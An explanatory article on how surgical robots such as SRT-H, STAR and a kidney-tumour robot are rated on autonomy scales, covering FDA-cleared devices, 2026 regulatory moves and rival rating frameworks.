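Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders that it had not seen before. It completed all 17 tasks on each one, and nobody intervened in its decisions. In one case the clip applier closed in on both tubes, and the first network redirected it to a single tube. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reported that the robot also still worked when the researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dye. The robot still needed people to load clips and change instruments, and it paused for them to do so.

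The first network chose the right next task 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong instruction does not necessarily ruin the operation, because another follows three seconds later. Eight successes out of eight is encouraging, but a robot that failed one operation in ten would still have a 43% chance of completing eight in a row. SRT-H was about 41% slower than a surgeon in a preliminary comparison. It was tested on organs outside the body, which do not bleed or move with breathing.

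In their summary, Kim and colleagues claimed "step-level autonomy" but gave no number from the 2017 scale. *ImitateCholec*, which describes a public dataset for the same stage of surgery, uses "phase-level autonomy" instead. Kim and colleagues also wrote that the robot operated "fully autonomously", which a reader could easily confuse with full autonomy, the name of Level 5. Some later descriptions overstate what the robot did. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, wrote that robots had performed gallbladder removals autonomously. This may refer to SRT-H, which performed only one stage of the operation, and not in a living body.

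Robots that learn from demonstrations have not progressed as far in suturing as STAR, which has a special tool that replaces the wrist movements of sewing with the press of a button. A robot with ordinary da Vinci instruments has to pick up a curved needle, push it through the tissue at the right point and tie a knot. *SutureBot* (2025) introduced a benchmark for these steps, with 1,890 demonstrations, because nobody had yet shown a physical robot performing the whole sequence autonomously.

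Chen, Chen and colleagues were still testing needle pick-up as a separate task in *SurgVIL* (August 2026), along with the cutting step of gallbladder removal. Robots trained only on phantoms often fail when the tissue looks different. Adding surgical videos to the training data made their robot considerably better on real tissue.

### Removing kidney tumours

A partial nephrectomy removes a kidney tumour with a rim of healthy tissue and leaves the rest of the kidney in place. If the surgeon cuts into the tumour, cancer cells may remain, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues built a robot for this operation and reported their results in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (September 2026).

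A scan taken before surgery shows where the tumour is, but the kidney changes shape as the robot cuts and pulls it, and healthy tissue soon hides the tumour from the camera. The robot therefore images the exposed surface again before each cut. A neural network, trained on simulated operations on that patient's kidney, estimates where the tumour is now. The robot plans a cut that should leave a 6 mm margin, displays the plan and waits for a human supervisor to approve it or request another image.

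Kilmer and colleagues ran eight operations on gel phantoms modelled on four patients' kidneys. The robot made 77 cuts without entering a tumour. The supervisor requested 20 new plans, eight of them in a single operation. If each request followed a rejected plan, the robot produced 97 plans and the supervisor rejected about one in five. The robot's vacuum gripper lost its hold three times, and a person had to reattach it.

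The supervisor rejected plans when the network's picture of the kidney clearly differed from the real one. Nobody knows how many of those plans would have cut into the tumour, so the robot and the supervisor share credit for the perfect record.

The robot needed repeated imaging to succeed. When it took only one image at the start, it cut into the tumour in three operations, and the supervisor stopped the fourth because the tools came too close together. A surgeon also removed all four tumours successfully, taking under 4 minutes on average compared with the robot's 12, and removed less than half as much kidney tissue as the robot. The surgeon's closest cuts were about 0.6 mm from the tumour on average, and the robot's were 2.2 mm away. The phantoms had no blood supply, so neither had to deal with bleeding.

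### How an approval step changes the level

Under the 2017 definitions, the level of each of these robots depends more on whether a human approves its plan than on how much it does alone.

| Robot | What a human does during the task | 2017 level | Developers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2016 | Monitors every step and adjusts about 42% of stitches | 2 | Level 2 |
| STAR, 2022 | Chooses a plan and corrects 17% of stitches in phantoms, 34% in pigs | 3 | Conditional autonomy |
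| SRT-H, 2025 | Loads clips and changes instruments | 2, arguably 4 | Step-level autonomy |
| Kidney robot, 2026 | Approves the plan for every cut | 3 | Supervised autonomy |

SRT-H cannot be at Level 3, because nobody selected or approved its strategy. It could be at Level 4 if choosing the next step, or deciding which tube to clip, counts as a medical decision. But the order of the steps came from the demonstrations, so the robot mainly had to recognise which step it had reached. One of its training labels was "place second clip on left tube", which suggests that it told the tubes apart by position. In a patient with unusual anatomy, identifying the duct would be a real medical decision. Chen and colleagues treated swapped positions of the duct and artery as a separate, harder test.

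That leaves Level 2, which is probably the best fit. But it puts SRT-H below the 2022 STAR, even though STAR's operator chose the plan and corrected the misses. The same oddity appeared with the previous section's hypothetical suturing robot.

Other versions of the scale give SRT-H a higher level. It comes close to Attanasio and colleagues' Level 4, since it works through a sequence of tasks and adjusts when something goes wrong. On Haidegger's scale it would reach Level 3 if clipping and cutting make up a large enough section of the operation. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Sungyun Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) still use the 2017 levels and write that robots can now imitate realistic surgery without human assistance, but they do not assign such robots a level.

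The kidney robot is easier to classify. It is at Level 3 because it proposes a strategy and a human approves it. In 2024, Rivero-Moreno and colleagues gave a future example of Level 4: a robot that removes cancerous tissue, adapts its plan to new images and spares healthy tissue. The kidney robot does much of this, but the researchers made the main medical decision, how wide a margin to leave, and set it at 6 mm based on surgical guidelines.

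Axel Krieger co-authored both the gallbladder and the kidney studies, whose teams made opposite choices about approval. The developers of SRT-H accept that the robot will make small mistakes, such as a missed grasp, and train it to recover. Kilmer and colleagues rejected this approach for tumours because a wrong cut often goes unseen and cannot be undone. Their approval step guards against this danger and also puts the kidney robot at Level 3. Without it, the robot would act more independently but would drop to Level 2, unless planning a cut counts as a medical decision.

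## Rating real devices: regulators, surgeons and rival scales, 2024 to 2026

The research robots in the previous section worked on phantoms, excised organs or pigs. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) studied robots that operate on patients. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, they reviewed the surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 and rated how autonomous each one was. Their scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), is a version of the 2017 scale that also draws on Haidegger's levels and those of Attanasio and colleagues.

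### The robots on the US market

One researcher screened 37,981 database records and identified 49 robots. Lee and colleagues counted only robots whose instruments enter the body, so they excluded robots that deliver radiotherapy.

On the LASR scale, Level 0 is surgery without a robot, and Level 1 covers robots whose every movement the surgeon controls. A Level 2 robot carries out a preprogrammed action using information from the surgeon. A Level 3 robot proposes plans for each patient and carries out the one the surgeon selects or revises. A Level 4 robot picks the best plan itself, needs only the surgeon's approval, and must be able to finish the operation without help. The 2017 editorial included approval of the robot's chosen plan in Level 3.

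Lee and colleagues put 42 robots (86%) at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The table lists the seven above Level 1.

| Robot | LASR level | What it does by itself | First cleared | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera during abdominal surgery | 2017 | 510(k) |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes preset movements that help a doctor steer instruments through blood vessels | 2012 | 510(k) |
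| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map | 2017 | De Novo |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements during knee surgery | 2023 | 510(k) |
| Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes where to sample the prostate and positions the needle guide | 2011 | 510(k) |
| TSolution One | 3 | Plans a knee or hip operation and mills the bone | 2015 | 510(k) |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Plans and carries out the removal of hair follicles for transplant | 2011 | 510(k) |

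A robot's LASR level is the highest that any of its functions reaches. This is a clear rule, which the 2017 editorial lacked, but it puts Senhance, which can move its own camera, at the same level as AquaBeam, which cuts tissue.

Some of the ratings are debatable, and no second person checked them. For example, Lee and colleagues rated tremor filtering as Level 1 but rated TMINI, which also corrects for the surgeon's hand, as Level 2.

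Lee and colleagues had little evidence for the trend they saw toward greater autonomy. Three of the four Level 2 robots reached the market in 2017 or later, but all three Level 3 products were first cleared by 2015, before Yang and colleagues proposed the scale. These dates are also uncertain evidence, because Lee and colleagues grouped older models with their successors, so a product may have gained its autonomous functions years after its first clearance.

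### The 2017 predictions

Yang and colleagues had predicted in 2017 that some future robots would fall into Class III and need PMA. All 49 robots were in Class II, partly because Lee and colleagues set out to study Class II robots and did not search the FDA's PMA database. They also wrote that the FDA regulates all surgical robots as Class II, following the precedent of AESOP, the first one it cleared, in 1993. They considered PMA possible for Levels 4 and 5 but found no robots at those levels, so the prediction is still untested.

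Below Level 4, a robot's level doesn't seem to have determined its route to market. The FDA cleared 44 of the robots through 510(k), including all three at Level 3. Five went through De Novo, four of them at Level 1. This fits the FDA's rules, under which a device goes through De Novo when it lacks a predicate, whatever its level.

Autonomy may have had more effect on the evidence that manufacturers supplied. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical data, with six of the seven at Levels 2 and 3 having it but 13 of the 42 at Level 1. If level and clinical data were unrelated, a gap at least this large in favour of the higher levels would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The type of operation, rather than autonomy, could still explain the gap.

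Lee and colleagues explained that current Level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by having the surgeon review what the robot will do. The surgeon's approval, the step that raises a robot to Level 3, may therefore also make the robot easier for the FDA to clear. Lee and colleagues doubted that surgeon review would be enough for more autonomous robots. They also warned of "predicate creep", in which a series of 510(k) clearances, each for a modest change, ends with a device far more complex than the first.

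Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots", on the grounds that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. By Lee and colleagues' ratings, seven of the 49 systems do not need such control.

### Regulators in 2026

The FDA took up autonomy more directly in 2026. In August, Agler, an official from its surgical devices office, gave a talk on the risks and benefits of autonomy, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026). In September the agency issued draft guidance on surgical robots (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). By October it had included surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

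The FDA's draft guidance keeps the term "robotically assisted surgical devices". The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reports in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* that industry and patient groups asked the agency to limit its cybersecurity requirements and address questions about animal testing and simulation.

On 2 December the FDA opened a two-day workshop on robots that act autonomously or that a surgeon operates remotely. The announcement, FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), says the workshop is meant to advance "the understanding" of such devices, which suggests that the agency is still working out how to assess them. It also frames the assessment in terms of benefit and risk. Remote surgery is at Level 0 on the 2017 scale, but a lost connection could be as dangerous as a bad decision by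 an autonomous robot.

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. It still reviews surgeon-controlled robots through the 510(k) route. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared force-feedback instruments for the da Vinci in March, 89 days after receiving the application.

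Lee and colleagues cautioned that levels do not fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. This is a good reason not to tie requirements to a level. In their results, a robot that harvests hair follicles is at Level 3, while the da Vinci, which surgeons use for heart operations, is at Level 1. Rules based on LASR levels alone would demand more of the hair transplant robot than of the da Vinci.

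Some surgeons have proposed sorting devices by risk instead. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues describe three tiers in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a working draft on the website of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. The highest tier includes any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself. It also includes MIRA and Versius, two new robots that surgeons control, while a robot that uses AI to move a camera is in the middle tier. The draft needs work because it puts "semi-autonomous" devices in both the middle and highest tiers.

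Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argued that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation was written for devices that stay the same once certified, so it cannot govern one that keeps learning. They also cited a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* to license autonomous clinical AI and reassess it continuously. The proposal resembles the 2017 editorial's idea of licensing robots like surgeons.

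Chinese and European regulators have already accepted dental implant robots that can drill by themselves under supervision. Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues (2026) listed ten systems in *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*. China has approved four that can drill this way, and one of them, Yakebot, can also be sold in the European Union. The only robot on the list with US clearance, Yomi, guides a drill that the dentist holds.

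### One machine, several levels

Other authors have rated the same kinds of machine quite differently. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (Knudsen, Ghaffar and colleagues, 2024) used levels to sort recent research. *Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness* (George, 2026) used them to discuss how hospitals should manage robots. Gumbs and colleagues used them to argue that surgeons already accept autonomous machines.

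| Machine | Level | Who gave it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | 0 | 2017 editorial, Knudsen and colleagues, George | The surgeon directs every movement |
| | 1 | Haidegger, Lee and colleagues, Gumbs and colleagues | The robot assists, though the surgeon stays in control |
| Robots that cut bone | 2 | Haidegger | Cutting bone is one task within the operation |
| | 3 | Lee and colleagues | The robot proposes the plan and the surgeon approves it |
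| | 3 | Knudsen and colleagues | The robot performs a step by itself after a human sets it up |
| | 4 | Gumbs and colleagues | The machine cuts the tissue under supervision |
| STAR, 2022 | 3 | Two of its developers | The robot offers plans and the operator chooses |
| | 4 | Knudsen and colleagues | The robot does the whole of one suturing task |

Researchers rate teleoperation differently mostly because they define Level 0 differently. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for surgery without a robot, so even the simplest robot has to be at Level 1. Knudsen and colleagues include both ordinary surgery and teleoperation in Level 0. No one cited in the table disputes that the surgeon is in control, so a reader can convert one rating to the other.

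The ratings for bone cutting are harder to reconcile because they use different criteria. Haidegger considered how much of the operation the robot performs, Lee and colleagues looked at who makes the plan, and Gumbs and colleagues asked whether a hand or a machine alters the tissue. A robot that cuts bone to a plan drawn entirely by the surgeon would fall to Level 2 on the LASR scale but stay at Level 4 for Gumbs and colleagues.

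Gumbs and colleagues also put laser eye surgery at Level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the laser then follows a programmed sequence. This is close to LASR's definition of Level 2. They describe the cardiac pacemaker as Level 5 "in all but name", because it senses, decides and acts for years without a clinician. In the 2017 editorial, however, Level 5 meant a robotic surgeon that could perform an entire operation. Gumbs and colleagues rate devices by how little a human takes part, even when the machine's job is simple.

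Even a single author can be inconsistent. George places task autonomy at Level 3 and, in the next sentence, at Level 2.

### The claim that surgery has reached Level 4

In June 2026 Jacobs, a professor of surgery, wrote in the *Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons* that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4 (high autonomy)". The article is a personal view, and a disclaimer distinguishes it from the College's position. Jacobs listed the 2017 levels just before this claim but did not name a Level 4 robot.

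Lee and colleagues found nothing above Level 3. Their search ended in December 2023, so it would have missed any later robot, but reviews from 2026 do not report one. Sungyun Yang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that commercial systems operate at lower levels. The same month, Wu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Toward Autonomous Clinics* that most surgical robots in use still have low autonomy.

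Wu and colleagues do describe a more autonomous robot that has treated patients. It repaired abdominal aortic aneurysms through the blood vessels in four patients, all successfully and without major complications. A surgeon supervised from a console and could take over. Wu and colleagues called this "task-based autonomy", the third of their four categories.

The examples elsewhere in Jacobs's article don't support Level 4 either. One is the gallbladder removal, which probably did not involve a living patient. In the other, a surgeon in London removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar. The surgeon controlled the robot, so it was at Level 0 on the scale Jacobs quoted.

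The wording of the levels may have contributed to the mistake. Jacobs summarised Level 4 as a robot that "makes decisions" under human supervision, whereas the editorial specified medical decisions. Without the word "medical", many machines could qualify. The claim would also be true on Gumbs and colleagues' reading, but by that reading surgery reached Level 4 years ago, when robots began milling bone.

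### Refining the number or replacing it

Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues applied the 2017 scale to dental implant robots but divided Level 2 in two. With a "semi-active" robot, the surgeon moves the arm into the patient's mouth and the robot then drills. An "active" robot also reaches the site by itself, once someone has defined its path in and out. Of the ten systems they listed, four are at Level 1, five are semi-active and one is active. The difference is easy to observe, and it matters because an arm that enters the mouth unaided could hit the lips or teeth.

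Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, designed a new scale that also covers software. Systems at Level 2 only give advice, and they may act only from Level 3 upward. Implant robots that follow an approved path are therefore at Level 3, although Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues put them no higher than Level 2. A Level 5 system works without real-time supervision but only within narrow limits, which would be Level 4 on the scale for cars.

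Shujaat rates each function separately. In one implant system, the software that outlines the anatomy on a scan could be at Level 2 while the drilling is at Level 3. Each rating has a "clinical operating domain", which specifies the patients, procedures and settings for which the function has been validated. Shujaat also takes account of whether a mistake can be undone. A system that plans orthodontic aligners could have the same level as a robot that drills bone, but badly planned aligners can be replaced and the drilled bone cannot. Nobody has yet tested whether different people using this scale would give the same ratings.

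In *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026) divided a whole colonoscopy into tasks and rated each on the LASR scale. They caution that applying the scale to software is only an analogy. They put software that highlights possible polyps at Level 1 and a robot that keeps the instrument centred in the bowel at Level 2. They rated advancing the instrument, inspecting the bowel wall, treating what is found and writing the report at "1–2".

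These numbers hardly distinguish the tasks. The other columns in Manfredi and colleagues' tables are more useful because they show how good the evidence is, how each function might fail and what the clinician should do then. Randomised trials support polyp detection, while automatic centring is still experimental. The doctor's own inspection is the safeguard if the software misses a polyp, and the doctor takes over by hand if the robot's navigation fails.

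Wu and colleagues proposed replacing the single label with four linked descriptions:

- what the robot can sense, plan or do
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the work can proceed without human input
- who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and is accountable

This would help readers compare STAR with the gallbladder robot, which the 2017 levels place lower. The third description would show how far each robot worked without human input, and the fourth would show that only STAR needed approval for its plan. Without having to decide which robot ranks higher, readers could see that the gallbladder robot acted more independently.

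Wu and colleagues did not consistently follow their own advice. They also defined four categories, from low to high autonomy, and their table of clinical and preclinical studies gives each system a category or range instead of the four descriptions.

*The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, has a longer list of what the developer would declare for each automated function: where it works, what conditions it needs, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands over control, who can override it and who is accountable. These declarations would be far more useful than a level of autonomy to a surgeon preparing to supervise the robot, but they would take much longer to read.

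The argument for keeping a number is that people need a short way to talk about autonomy. Shujaat argues that levels give researchers, clinicians, regulators and companies "a shared vocabulary", and Gumbs and colleagues want hospitals to name the level of every tool in the operating room. Lee and colleagues could summarise 49 robots by reporting that 86% were at Level 1, which is quicker to understand than a set of four descriptions would be.

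But people don't always give the levels the same meaning. Petrella and Rizzo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, repeated the LASR percentages correctly but wrote that the Level 3 robots could suture or manipulate tissue by themselves. The three robots mill bone, guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. A reader who knew only a robot's level number could easily make the same mistake. Including the name of the scale and a sentence on what the robot does with each rating would prevent this.
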